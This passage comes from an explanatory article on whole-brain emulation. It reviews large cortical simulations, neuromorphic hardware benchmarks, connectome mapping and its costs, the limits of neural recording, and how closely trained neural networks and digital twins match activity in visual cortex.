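Markram told audiences in 2009 that a human brain could be built in ten years, and in 2013 the European Union made his proposal the basis of the Human Brain Project, with a planned budget of about €1 billion. Within a year, hundreds of neuroscientists had signed an open letter objecting to the project's narrow focus on simulation, its management and a plan to drop much of the research on cognition. In 2015 a mediation committee largely agreed with the critics. The project then replaced its three-person leadership, which included Markram, and changed its central aim from simulating a human brain to providing tools and data that other laboratories could use.

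The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023, after spending about €607 million, of which the EU paid €406 million. It left behind a detailed atlas of the human brain, an online research platform called EBRAINS, and two families of brain-inspired computers, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS. It also supported the Virtual Brain, software that models each brain region with a few equations instead of simulating individual neurons. Surgeons are testing personalised versions of it to locate the source of a patient's seizures. The software may be the project's most useful product. The project didn't produce a cellular simulation of a human brain that could perceive or act.

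### The microcircuit that hardware designers race to run

Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann published a much simpler model in 2014. It represents the tissue under about a square millimetre of cortical surface, with roughly 77,000 point neurons in four layers, each containing one excitatory and one inhibitory population. Its appeal was that every neuron had a realistic number of synapses. Earlier modellers had used fewer and couldn't be sure how that affected the activity.

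The model became a standard test for computers. Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive community race*, collected the results, which include these:

| Year | Hardware | Seconds per simulated second | Energy per synaptic event (microjoules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 24 ordinary processors | 2.5 | 9.9 |
| 2018 | SpiNNaker | 20 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker with better software | 1 | 0.6 |
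| 2021 | One graphics processor | 1.06 | 0.25 |
| 2023 | One newer graphics processor | 0.27 | 0.074 |
| 2023 | 35 reconfigurable chips | 0.05 | 0.048 |

A synaptic event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse, and ten seconds of the model's activity involve about 9.6 billion of them. Simulating those ten seconds took about 95,000 joules on the 24 processors and about 460 joules on the reconfigurable chips, whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. Real tissue uses an estimated 19 to 760 femtojoules per event, or less than a hundredth of a joule for the same number of events. Brains are therefore at least 60,000 times more efficient than the best machine in the table.

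To count as correct, a new run has to match the reference statistics for how often the cells fire, how irregular their firing is, and how correlated it is. That is a weak test of whether the model resembles cortex. Senk and colleagues cite work in which giving every synapse of the same kind the same strength didn't change the measures of correlation. In a real cortex, much of what the animal has learned depends on differences between individual synapses, but the benchmark would give the same result for a network without those differences.

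The benchmark doesn't include a task either. Its neurons fire in response to steady or random background input, and the strengths of its synapses are fixed. Speed still matters for learning, which takes an animal minutes or hours, because a model has to simulate all of that time. The hardware developers now want to run the benchmark 100 times faster than real time. BrainScaleS runs 10,000 times faster than biology by giving each neuron its own analogue circuit, but so far it can hold only a reduced version of the model. Senk and colleagues expect that adding plasticity will slow every machine down, and say that researchers can't study it in larger models with current software.

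Some neuromorphic computers, which imitate networks of spiking neurons in their design, are far larger than this benchmark needs. Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, can hold 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Zhejiang University's Darwin Monkey, from 2025, can hold more than 2 billion neurons and over 100 billion synapses on about 2,000 watts. These figures are capacities and don't describe a model of any brain. They allow about 110 synapses per neuron for Hala Point and about 50 for Darwin Monkey, whereas neurons in the neocortex have thousands. Intel intended its machine for research on efficient AI and scientific computing. The Zhejiang team reported that Darwin Monkey ran a version of the DeepSeek language model and simulations of animal brains of various sizes. The language model result is evidence about the chips as AI hardware, not about whether anyone has copied cortical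 tissue.

### The mouse cortex on Fugaku

The largest simulation with branching neurons is a model of the whole mouse cortex. A team from Japan and the Allen Institute in Seattle presented it at a supercomputing conference in November 2025. According to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*, the model has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. The team took cell properties and the strength of the links between regions from the Allen Institute's databases, and ran the model on about 146,000 nodes of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku.

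Each neuron in the model has hundreds of compartments, and simulating one second of activity took up to 32 seconds (GeekWire, 2025). Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the model at the Allen Institute and co-wrote the brain emulation report by Zanichelli and colleagues, said simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time. He thinks a simulation of a macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, would fit on the same machine.

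The neurons are simplified, despite their many compartments. The developers' page for Neulite, the simulation software, calls them "perisomatic", which means that only the area around the cell body has the channels that generate spikes, and the dendrites conduct signals passively. The model therefore lacks the electrical events in the apical dendrite that the burst rules depend on. It also has about 2,900 synapses per neuron, roughly half as many as a real mouse neocortex.

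The published animation shows the model at rest. The model has no plasticity and no neuromodulators, and Arkhipov told GeekWire that its sensory input is not very detailed. He also warned that running a brain model on a supercomputer doesn't mean the model "is complete or accurate". The Allen Institute's announcement promoted it as a virtual copy of a mouse cortex, but the institute's *Computational Modeling* page more accurately lists it as a proof of concept. Even if the team added plasticity, simulating the three weeks from a mouse's birth to weaning at this speed would occupy most of Fugaku for nearly two years.

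### Runs at the scale of the human brain

Lu and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, built a model with 86 billion point neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses from scans of a team member's brain. They divided his brain into about 24,000 small blocks and assigned neurons to each in proportion to its grey matter. The model ran on 14,012 graphics processors and took 65 to 119 seconds to simulate one second, depending on how often the neurons fired.

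This team did compare its model with a real brain. It simulated the changes in blood oxygen that functional MRI detects, and kept adjusting the synapses so that the signal in each block followed the one from the man's scan. At rest, the two signals had an average correlation of 0.93, but a high figure was likely because the procedure could correct the model at every new scan. The team fitted a model of only 200 million neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the full number, and then enlarged it. The signals stayed much the same, so a scan of this kind can't show whether the other 99.8 per cent of the neurons behave correctly.

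Lu and colleagues also describe a visual task, in which the man looked at 30 pictures and rated how pleasant each one was. The team estimated from his scans what input his primary visual area had received, injected that into the same area of the model, and let the activity spread. The model never received the pictures themselves. Its match with the scans across the rest of the brain fell to an average correlation of 0.53. The team then predicted his ratings from the model's activity, using a formula trained on his real brain activity. The predictions had a correlation of 0.575 with his ratings, so they account for about a third of the variation in them. This suggests that the large-scale wiring carries signals to roughly the right places, but the man's own brain had already done the seeing and judging before the model received input estimated from his scans.

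A Chinese group set the record for the number of synapses simulated in September 2026. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 86 billion point neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 11.2 million processor cores in Shenzhen. To save memory, the computer can store a small seed for a random-number generator instead of a list of synapses, and regenerate the same synapses from it whenever a neuron fires. In a smaller test, this method and a more compact index together reduced memory use to 22 per cent of the original.

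The method works only because the synapses never change. Once learning changes a synapse, its strength can no longer be computed from the seed, and the computer has to store it. Feng and colleagues left out plasticity for a different reason: biologists don't know enough to set its parameters across a whole brain. The paper shows the spikes that the run produced in 5,638 neurons of the touch area, about one in every 15 million neurons in the model, under settings meant to represent a healthy brain and one with epilepsy. The healthy version fires more steadily, but Feng and colleagues judged this by eye and didn't compare the difference with recordings from patients.

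### Whether any of the models learned, perceived or acted

| Model | Neurons | Type of neuron | Synapses per neuron | Lasting change in synapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM cat-scale run (2009) | 1.6 billion | Point | about 5,500 | Yes |
| Microcircuit (2014) | 77,000 | Point | about 3,900 | No |
| Blue Brain (2015) | 31,000 | Branching | about 1,200 | Only in a later version |
| Lu and colleagues | 86 billion | Point | about 560 | No |
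| Mouse cortex on Fugaku (2025) | about 9 million | Branching | about 2,900 | No |
| Feng and colleagues | 86 billion | Point | about 1,200 | No |

None of these models controlled a body or chose between actions. The best example of perception comes from a smaller model with about 52,000 point neurons, a version of the Allen Institute's models of the mouse's primary visual area. In 2022, Guozhang Chen, Franz Scherr and Wolfgang Maass trained it on five visual tasks, including recognising handwritten digits and noticing when a picture had changed. It did them well, and kept working when the researchers added noise to the images.

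So a network with the cell types and connection patterns of real cortex can perform useful visual tasks. But it learned to do this through backpropagation, which adjusted its synapses from outside, rather than through a learning rule of its own.

### Simulation as a research instrument

Most modellers would say that these are the wrong questions. Rambler's article on the Fugaku model, *Ученые воспроизвели кору головного мозга на компьютере*, explains that engineers design an AI system to produce a useful result, whereas this model is supposed to reproduce the biology even if it never does anything useful. Researchers can stop the model, change one type of cell, and run the same second again, which they can't do with an animal. Modha also called his cat-scale model a scientific instrument. Markram was the exception, telling IEEE Spectrum in 2009 that he wanted a machine that would one day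 be conscious and talk back to him.

Cell-by-cell simulations have already produced findings. In 2023 Atle Rimehaug and colleagues used a model of a mouse visual area, with more than 50,000 neurons with branching dendrites, to explain the electrical signals that probes record when a mouse sees a flash. The model's firing rates could match the recordings while its pattern of currents was still wrong. Moving synapses to different parts of the dendrites corrected the currents and hardly affected the firing. A point-neuron model couldn't have shown this, because its cells have no dendrites. Rimehaug and colleagues also found that the later part of the response depended on feedback from a higher visual area.

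The proposed medical uses, though, demand high accuracy. To test an epilepsy drug, a model would have to respond to it as a patient's cortex does, and for the same reasons. Arkhipov has warned that small models sometimes behave like real tissue for the wrong biological reasons, according to Rambler, which cites Popular Mechanics. Larger models can have the same problem, because every added region brings more unmeasured parameters.

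Zanichelli and colleagues would therefore start with worms, young zebrafish and fruit flies. In these animals, researchers can hope to map the wiring, record the activity and identify the molecules in the same individual, then remove details from the model one at a time to find out which matter. For mammals, Zanichelli's group thinks the main hardware limits are memory and the connections between processors, but that the shortage of data is a more fundamental problem.

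## Wiring maps and recordings: what has been measured and what is missing

The largest simulations use random wiring because nobody has measured the wiring of a whole mammalian neocortex. To replace the random wiring, a modeller needs a connectome, which is a map of the individual synapses between neurons, and recordings of what those neurons do in a living animal. A tissue copy needs both. For an algorithm copy, they are evidence about how the cortex learns, and a functional match needs neither.

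### How a connectome is made

Making a connectome destroys the brain. Researchers preserve the dead tissue with chemicals, cut it into extremely thin slices, image each slice with an electron microscope, trace every cell from slice to slice, and proofread the result. The largest detailed map of neocortex comes from the MICrONS project (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks), which covered about a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes how the project carried out each step.

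A machine cut the tissue into nearly 28,000 sections, each about 40 nanometres thick. People watched in shifts around the clock for 12 days, ready to stop the blade, because an axon is hard to follow across several missing sections. Five automated microscopes then took about six months to produce two petabytes (two million gigabytes) of images. Software joined about 95 million image tiles and corrected the distortions from cracks and folds. Neural networks traced the outlines of more than 200,000 cells, including many that are not neurons, and found 524 million synapses. In a sample that people had also marked, 96 per cent of the synapses the software found were real, but it missed 11 per cent of the real ones. The actual total is therefore probably closer to 565 million.

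Proofreading takes the most work. The software traces dendrites well but often loses thin axons or joins pieces of different cells. Correcting one axon takes 100 to 1,000 edits, and a full-time proofreader can make 400 to 600 a week, so a single axon can take from a day to two and a half weeks. By September 2024, proofreaders had corrected the axons of 1,433 neurons, about 1 per cent of those in the volume, but had not followed every axon to its end.

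### What a wiring map leaves out

Electron microscopes show the shapes of cells and very little of their chemistry. The size of a synapse is a rough guide to its strength, but as Zanichelli and colleagues explain, the images don't show which receptors the synapse has or which ion channels are in the cell. Both affect how strongly a neuron responds. Most maps also miss many gap junctions, where electrical signals pass directly from one cell to another.

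Neuromodulators are another gap in the data, because they can act on cells that share no synapse with the cell that released them. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm *C. elegans* one at a time and watched the others respond. They tested more than 23,000 pairs. Signals often travelled differently than the wiring map predicted, partly because neurons also communicate through chemicals released outside synapses. The mouse brain contains several hundred such signalling molecules, and researchers have sensors for only a few.

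A connectome doesn't contain the learning rule either. It shows the synapses at one moment, and because mapping destroys the tissue, nobody can map the same brain before and after the animal learns something. Researchers could compare trained animals with untrained ones, but they would have to separate the effects of training from ordinary differences between individuals. Even in worms, whose nervous systems are unusually alike, 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ between two individuals of the same age.

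### MICrONS and its machine-learning aim

IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies, paid for MICrONS in the hope of better AI. In a 2016 Quanta article excerpted in Slashdot's *Mapping The Brain To Build Better Machines*, the programme's head, Jacob Vogelstein, said MICrONS aimed to "revolutionize machine learning" by working out the brain's algorithms. The article gave an estimate of 3 to 15 million synapses for the cubic millimetre, at least 35 times fewer than the software found.

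The project's great strength is that the researchers recorded the activity of the mouse's neurons before mapping them. Over 14 sessions of about 84 minutes each, they showed the mouse film clips, sports videos and artificial patterns, and recorded the responses of about 76,000 excitatory neurons. Experts then matched more than 15,000 neurons in the wiring map to cells in the recordings. In 1979 Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, gave a dataset of this kind as an example of something neuroscientists should not bother asking for.

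One proofread cell from the upper layers shows how detailed the map is. It sends signals through 1,412 synapses, and the researchers traced about three-quarters of these to a receiving cell with a known cell body. Of the synapses they could classify, 662 were on excitatory cells and 275 on inhibitory ones. They also had recordings of the receiving cell for 365 of the 1,412.

The clearest result about wiring is a "like-to-like" rule: excitatory neurons that respond to similar things are more likely to connect. Earlier experiments had found this within small regions, and MICrONS showed that it also holds across layers and between visual areas. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* measured what each neuron responds to using a digital twin, an artificial neural network trained on the recordings to predict the neurons' responses to new videos. Other MICrONS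 studies found that different types of inhibitory cell connect to different targets, and that cell types that look alike can be told apart by their wiring.

We can't tell from the like-to-like wiring pattern which learning rule produced it. The pattern fits Hebb's proposal that synapses strengthen between cells that are active together, but artificial recurrent networks developed a similar preference when the researchers trained them on a simple classification task.

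So far MICrONS has not met its machine-learning aim. The findings that Bae and colleagues list concern cell types, wiring and visual responses, and don't include a better way to train a machine. Machine learning helped the project more than the reverse, since neural networks aligned the images, traced the cells and found the synapses. Machine vision improved enormously between 2016 and 2025 without the map. The main papers came out only in April 2025 and proofreading continues, so it is early to judge the project, but more proofreading won't show how the mouse learned, because the data are a snapshot of one adult animal.

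### A fragment of human cortex

In 2024 Alexander Shapson-Coe and colleagues published a map of about a cubic millimetre of human temporal cortex, which surgeons had removed from a 45-year-old patient with drug-resistant epilepsy. The fragment contains about 16,000 neurons, far fewer than the similar volume of mouse cortex, because human neurons are more widely spaced. Zanichelli and colleagues report that only 104 of the fragment's neurons have been fully proofread.

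Most connected pairs of neurons in the map share a single synapse, but unexpectedly, a few axons make dozens on the same cell. Nobody knows whether this is normal or related to the patient's illness. Another complication is that the tissue's blood vessels had collapsed and the ends of the support cells around them were swollen, according to *Ultrastructure of precapillary sphincters and the neurovascular unit*. The fragment is less than a millionth of a human brain, and there are no recordings of what its neurons did in the patient, so it can't be used to test a tissue copy in the way that the mouse data can.

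### What a whole mouse brain would cost

Connectomes have become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original map of *C. elegans* cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, compared with roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Most of the saving comes from automatic tracing. In the fruit fly, an early project needed 11 hours of human work per neuron, and a later one needed about 19 minutes of proofreading.

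At $100 per neuron, the 70 million neurons of a mouse brain would still cost $7 billion. That is also the low end of the range that the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, gave in 2023 for proofreading alone. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* summarises Wellcome's estimates as $200–300 million for imaging, $7–21 billion for proofreading and up to 17 years of work. E11 Bio (2024) adds about $800 million for aligning the images and tracing the cells. Wellcome's own page, *Scaling connectomics*, says manual proofreading might take around 100,000 person-years.

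The Asimov Press essay, whose author co-wrote the brain emulation report with Zanichelli, now considers $100 million and five years achievable. That is about $1.40 per neuron. The estimate depends on three techniques:

- Expansion microscopy soaks the tissue in a polymer that swells until the tissue is up to 20 times wider. Synapses then become large enough for a light microscope, which can also detect labelled proteins and so supply some of the chemistry that electron microscopes miss.
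- Protein barcodes, developed by the non-profit organisation E11 Bio, give each neuron its own combination of proteins. If the software loses an axon and finds it again further on, the matching barcode shows that both pieces belong to the same cell.
- PATHFINDER, a tracing system from Google Research, reduces the number of errors that people have to correct. Asimov Press gives its proofreading speed as about 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour.

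The $100 million estimate is a plausible target but looks optimistic as a forecast. At PATHFINDER's speed, a mouse brain, with a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres, would take about 7.4 million hours. If these are hours of human work, they come to roughly 3,700 person-years, down from 100,000. Paying those people only $27,000 a year each would still use up the entire $100 million. The barcodes would have to remove most of this work, and E11 Bio has demonstrated them on only about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, one 50,000th of a mouse brain. In that test, they made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as with a single colour.

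Imaging is closer to the required speed. A group using expansion microscopy imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours, finely enough to trace its cells. At that rate, imaging a whole mouse brain would take about 75 microscopes five years, not counting tissue preparation.

The main achievement of 2026 was a map of a much smaller brain. In September, researchers at Google and the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia published a map of the complete central nervous system of a male fruit fly, which has more than 166,000 neurons, according to *O cérebro de uma mosca foi mapeado por completo*. Other scientists had had access to a version of the map since 2025. The team used generative AI to fill in the small gaps between blocks of tissue so the tracing software could follow neurons across them, according to IBTimes Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of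 Fruit Fly Brain*. The next target is the whole brain of a young zebrafish.

*Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) calculates that a mouse brain has more than 28,000 times the volume of a fly's brain, and that a human brain has 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's. Current mouse projects aim to cover 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 per cent of the brain. One of them, a five-year project led by the Allen Institute, will cover parts of the loop that connects the cortex, basal ganglia and thalamus. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging the whole mouse brain in the same time would take 40 to 50 electron microscopes like the project's, each with 91 beams.

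Connectome-seq, described in Technology Networks' *RNA Barcoding Technique Maps Brain Circuits*, maps connections without tracing. It tags each neuron with a strand of RNA that also travels to the neuron's synapses. Researchers then isolate the synapses and read which two tags occur together in each. They have used it to map more than 1,000 neurons in a circuit that leads to the mouse cerebellum. The method might one day make it affordable to compare many brains, but it doesn't capture the shapes of the dendrites, which the more detailed tissue models need.

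### Recording neurons at work

Nobody has yet recorded every spike from every neuron in any animal's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues set the bar at 90 per cent of the neurons, recorded at the same time and with single spikes visible. The best recordings cover about 80 per cent of a young zebrafish's brain and half of the worm's neurons, but they are too slow to capture individual spikes. In mice, every method gives up either coverage or speed:

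| Method in mice | Neurons at once | Readings per second |
|---|---|---|
| Calcium imaging, head held still | up to about 1 million | 2 |
| Calcium imaging, animal moving freely | about 1,000 | 15 to 40 |
| Voltage imaging | more than 300 | 400 |
| Electrode probes | hundreds to a few thousand | enough to time each spike |

Calcium imaging uses a protein that glows when calcium enters a cell, which happens after the cell fires. It has recorded a million neurons, about 12 per cent of a mouse's neocortex, at two readings a second. That is too slow to distinguish a burst from the same number of separate spikes, and learning rules based on bursts depend on that difference. Voltage imaging and electrodes can distinguish them, but only in a tiny fraction of the cells that take part in learning a task.

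More money won't easily overcome the limits on recording single cells in the human neocortex. Brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can resolve single cells only about 1 to 1.5 millimetres deep. That is enough for the exposed surface of a mouse's thin neocortex, but the human neocortex is thicker and mostly hidden in folds. Researchers can record from single cells in it only at a few places, during medical treatment.

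Wiring maps don't have the same limit, because microscopes can keep imaging dead tissue for years. Zanichelli and colleagues expect detailed wiring maps for mammals long before matching recordings. This is another reason for them to start with small animals. They hope to learn from these animals how a neuron's structure and molecules determine its behaviour, and then to predict the behaviour of mammalian neurons that nobody can record. The plan is reasonable, but a tissue copy built this way would contain millions of neurons with predicted behaviour, and the predictions could be checked against only a small share of real neurons.

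### The worm after forty years

*C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons, is the obvious test of whether a wiring map is enough. John White and colleagues published its wiring map in 1986. Gerry Rubin, a senior author of the new fly map, was a student in the same laboratory in 1971. According to IBTimes Australia, he recalls that the worm group had bought a large computer to trace the neurons, realised within about two years that it wasn't powerful enough, and traced them by hand on photographic prints. The finished map combined data from several worms and included about 5,000 chemical synapses.

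Forty years later, no model reproduces everything the worm does. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has a simulated body that can crawl, but its neurons control the body without receiving any sensory feedback. BAAIWorm, published in 2024, adds that feedback, and its worm senses a chemical and crawls towards it in a realistic zigzag. The model includes 136 of the worm's neurons. Its designers had no measurements of the real synapse strengths, so they adjusted the model's synapses until its activity matched recordings. A third group trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict the neurons' activity for about 20 seconds. The group estimated that extending this to about two minutes would take recordings from some 8,400 worms.

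A map of the worm's 300 neurons hasn't produced a working simulated worm, and sceptics conclude that a map of billions won't produce a working cortex. Researchers in the field attribute the worm result to a lack of good data on anything but the wiring. Many of the worm's neurons don't fire ordinary spikes, and experimenters have measured the electrical properties of only a few. Researchers first used light to activate worm neurons in 2005, and recording most of the neurons in a moving worm is still difficult. No one has funded a large, coordinated effort, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

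Work on the fruit fly supports this reply. Philip Shiu's fly model combined the wiring map with predicted transmitters, which determined whether each connection excites or inhibits. It had only one fitted number, the overall strength of a synapse. Its predictions matched experiments in 91 per cent of 164 comparisons, mostly on feeding and grooming. In another 2024 study, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues gave a network the wiring of the fly's visual system and trained it to detect motion. Many of the model neurons then responded most strongly to the same stimuli as their real counterparts.

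These are good reasons to think that a wiring map can explain a lot about an inborn circuit. They are weaker evidence about the neocortex, where much of the function depends on learned differences between synapses. The neurons in Shiu's model are silent until something activates them, and the model does not include learning.

### A microprocessor as a test of method

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording asked whether neuroscientists would understand a brain if they had all the data. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a 1970s chip that ran early video games. Engineers understand this chip completely. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next one. A good method should reveal something like this cycle.

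Hobbyists had already photographed the chip and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. With this map, a simulation could run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall and record the state of every transistor. An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, although the chip physically has only one. Jonas and Kording then disabled the transistors one at a time. Disabling 1,565 of them had no effect, and disabling any of another 1,560 kept all the games from starting. The other 385 affected some games but not others, and a few stopped only Donkey Kong. Those few perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that this game happened to need, though a neuroscientist might mistake them for transistors specialized for Donkey Kong.

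Jonas and Kording conclude that more data may not lead to understanding without better methods of analysis. They also argue that the chip should have been easier to understand than a brain, since it is small, behaves predictably and allows any experiment.

The chip is an imperfect stand-in for a brain. The rules of Donkey Kong are in the game's software, so nobody could find them by removing transistors, whereas a brain stores much of what it has learned in its synapses. Neuroscientists also choose tasks that isolate one function, and Jonas and Kording accept that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. The result is still a problem for an algorithm copy, because applying these methods did not reveal the principle on which the chip works, even with complete wiring and complete recordings.

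The same experiment is more encouraging for copying tissue. Jonas and Kording stress that the wiring map was useful because it made the simulation possible, and the simulation ran the games without anyone having to rediscover how the chip worked. But it succeeded because the simulator's builders already knew exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs. Neuroscientists don't yet know that for most of the neurons in their maps.

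## How closely ordinary neural networks match the neocortex

Engineers train most neural networks to do a task, without trying to imitate cortex. These ordinary networks can still resemble it in their internal activity or in what they can do. About a year after AlexNet, Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that units in networks trained for object recognition responded to pictures much as neurons do in the inferotemporal cortex (IT) of monkeys. IT is the last area, after V1, V2 and V4, in the chain that primates use to recognise objects. The finding raised hopes that better AI would automatically bring better models of the brain.

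### Scoring a network against real neurons

The usual test has four steps:

1. Experimenters show a monkey many pictures, each of them several times, and average each neuron's responses.
2. They run the same pictures through the network and record the activity *x* of every unit in one layer.
3. Using about 90 per cent of the pictures, they find the weighted sum of those units, *r̂* = *b* + Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub> *x*<sub>*i*</sub>, that comes closest to the neuron's real response *r*.
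4. They use the same weights to predict the responses to the remaining pictures.

Explained variance measures how good the predictions are:

explained variance = 1 − Σ(*r* − *r̂*)² / Σ(*r* − *r̄*)²

Here *r̄* is the neuron's average response. A perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0.

Real neurons respond a little differently each time an animal sees the same picture, and no model can predict that noise. The noise ceiling is the score a perfect model would get. Suppose noise accounts for 20 per cent of the variation in a neuron's averaged responses, which puts the ceiling at 0.80. A model that explains 48 per cent of the variation then has a noise-corrected score of 0.48/0.80, or 60 per cent. Some groups instead report a correlation divided by its own ceiling. The same model would then score √0.60, or about 0.77, so correlation scores are higher than explained-variance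 scores for the same predictions.

The test is lenient because the weighted sum can combine thousands of units in whatever way best predicts each neuron. A good score means that the layer contains the information needed to predict the neuron, not that any unit in the network does what the neuron does.

### Brain-Score and its plateau

Brain-Score, a public leaderboard introduced by Martin Schrimpf and colleagues in 2018, applies such tests to any network that researchers submit. It also compares behaviour by checking whether a network confuses the same objects that primates do.

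At first, networks that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately also better predicted the responses of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex (IT). This continued until they reached about 70 per cent accuracy and explained about half the variance in those responses. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) found that the match with IT then declined as accuracy kept rising. It found the same reversal when it tested hundreds of networks on a second set of recordings. Of these networks, 111 recognised objects as accurately as people and four did better. EVA-02, one of those four, matched IT no better than MobileNetV3, a network from 2019.

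Linsley and colleagues think the newest networks recognise objects differently from people. They used an online game to have people mark the parts of a picture that matter for recognising the object. The most accurate networks relied less on those parts and more on things like backgrounds and watermarks. When the researchers trained networks to use the parts people had marked, the match with IT improved. This suggests that the problem is how engineers train the networks, and that neural networks can still be good models of vision.

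Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks themselves, so that differences in training would not confuse the comparison. They found a plateau instead of a decline. With *C* for the number of calculations used in training, in units of 10<sup>13</sup>, their fitted curves are:

- Match with neurons = 0.48 − 0.55 *C*<sup>−0.16</sup>
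- Match with behaviour = 1 − 1.4 *C*<sup>−0.06</sup>

The maximum on both scores is 1. Training with 10<sup>21</sup> calculations gives about 0.45 for neurons and 0.54 for behaviour. A thousand times as many calculations raise the neural score only to 0.47, but the behavioural score to 0.69. Gokce and Schrimpf conclude that larger networks may eventually match primates' behaviour in recognising objects. On their curve, though, a behavioural score of 0.9 would take about 10<sup>32</sup> calculations, far more than any training run so far has used.

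The plateau may partly reflect the data. That study's tests for V4 and IT use recordings from 88 and 168 electrodes, respectively, and a single set of 2,560 pictures. The scores also don't distinguish well between networks. *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations* (2024) reports that networks trained on different tasks, such as naming an object or judging its position, got very similar scores once they had at least a million training images. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) found much the same for networks with very different designs. The 2023 study also replaced the brain with an artificial network of known design, and the standard comparisons did not reliably identify that design. A network that worked like the visual cortex might therefore not be recognizable from its score.

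### A digital twin of mouse visual cortex

Training a network on the recordings themselves gives better predictions than training it to name objects. The digital twin used in the MICrONS wiring studies is an example. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) describes its four parts. One uses the mouse's eye movements to compute which part of the screen it sees. Another tracks running speed and pupil size, which indicate how alert the animal is. The core does most of the computing, and a readout for each neuron predicts its activity from a weighted sum of the core's 512 features at one position in the picture.

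The team trained the core on more than 900 minutes of responses to videos, from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. They then left it unchanged and fitted only the other parts to new mice. With less than 30 minutes of recordings from a new mouse, the typical neuron's normalised correlation passed 0.65, which corresponds to about 42 per cent of the variance that a perfect model could explain. Models trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour of recordings to reach that level.

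The twin also predicted responses to moving dots, noise patterns and still images, although it had trained only on natural videos. For the neurons most sensitive to the tilt of an edge, its prediction of the preferred tilt was typically within four degrees of the real neuron's. The 512 weights for each neuron also contained some information about its anatomy. A simple classifier used them to assign neurons to 11 anatomical types and was right 32 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent by chance.

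The twin is still not a copy of the tissue. The team recorded calcium signals six or seven times a second, so the twin predicts those signals rather than individual spikes. Its core combines two standard engineering designs and contains no cortical layers or inhibitory cells. It doesn't learn from the videos it receives after training. Wang and colleagues say that it covers only parts of the visual system, in mice that are passively watching.

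### A model of V4 small enough to inspect

A predictive network with millions of parameters, or adjustable numbers, is about as hard to understand as the tissue it models. In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) tried to make simpler models of V4, a middle stage in object recognition. They built a model with 60 million parameters, then compressed it into models with about 12,000 each that were almost as accurate.

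The 2023 version of the work, *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex* (Cowley, Stan and colleagues), reports recordings from three monkeys in 44 sessions, with about 50 neurons and 2,000 pictures in each. The large model feeds a picture through part of an existing recognition network, then averages the predictions of many smaller networks. It explained 60 per cent of the variance in the neurons' responses after correction for noise, compared with 45 per cent for the best network trained only to recognise objects.

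To compress the large model, the team had it predict responses to 12 million pictures, far more than they could show a monkey. They trained a small five-layer network on those predictions and removed the filters that contributed little. The resulting network explained 55 per cent of the variance. When they trained the small network directly on the recordings, it explained only 11 per cent, so they needed the large model. Each small network predicts the responses of just one neuron.

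To test the compact models on living neurons, the team then searched 500,000 photographs for the ones each model responded to most and showed them to the monkeys in a later session. The neurons responded about 2.4 times as strongly to these photographs as to random pictures. Changes to a picture that were barely visible to a person also raised or lowered the neurons' responses as the models predicted.

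Because the models are so small, the researchers could trace what happens inside them. The early filters, which detect features such as edges and colours, are similar across models, but each model combines them differently. The researchers worked out how one combination detects dots, which gives experimenters a specific circuit to look for in V4. In its announcement of the study, Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (2026) links dot detectors to faces, where the eyes look like dots, but it cites no test of that idea. A mature V4 neuron looks simpler in this study than it did when huge networks were used to predict its responses. The study doesn't explain how the neuron came to detect dots.

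### Does prediction explain anything?

In November 2026 the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain it, and whether understanding the brain requires modelling the body too. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are investing tens of millions of dollars in these predictive models.

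Supporters of digital twins mostly see them as research instruments. In IBM's *The brain in the machine*, Takuya Ito of IBM Research compares large AI models to a new imaging technology. Researchers can run far more experiments on a twin than on an animal, then check the interesting results in living tissue. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, researchers gave a predictive model of mouse V1 10,000 patches cut from photographs for each neuron, more than anyone could show a mouse for every neuron. They found neurons that need a particular pattern in one part of their field of view but tolerate many patterns in the other.

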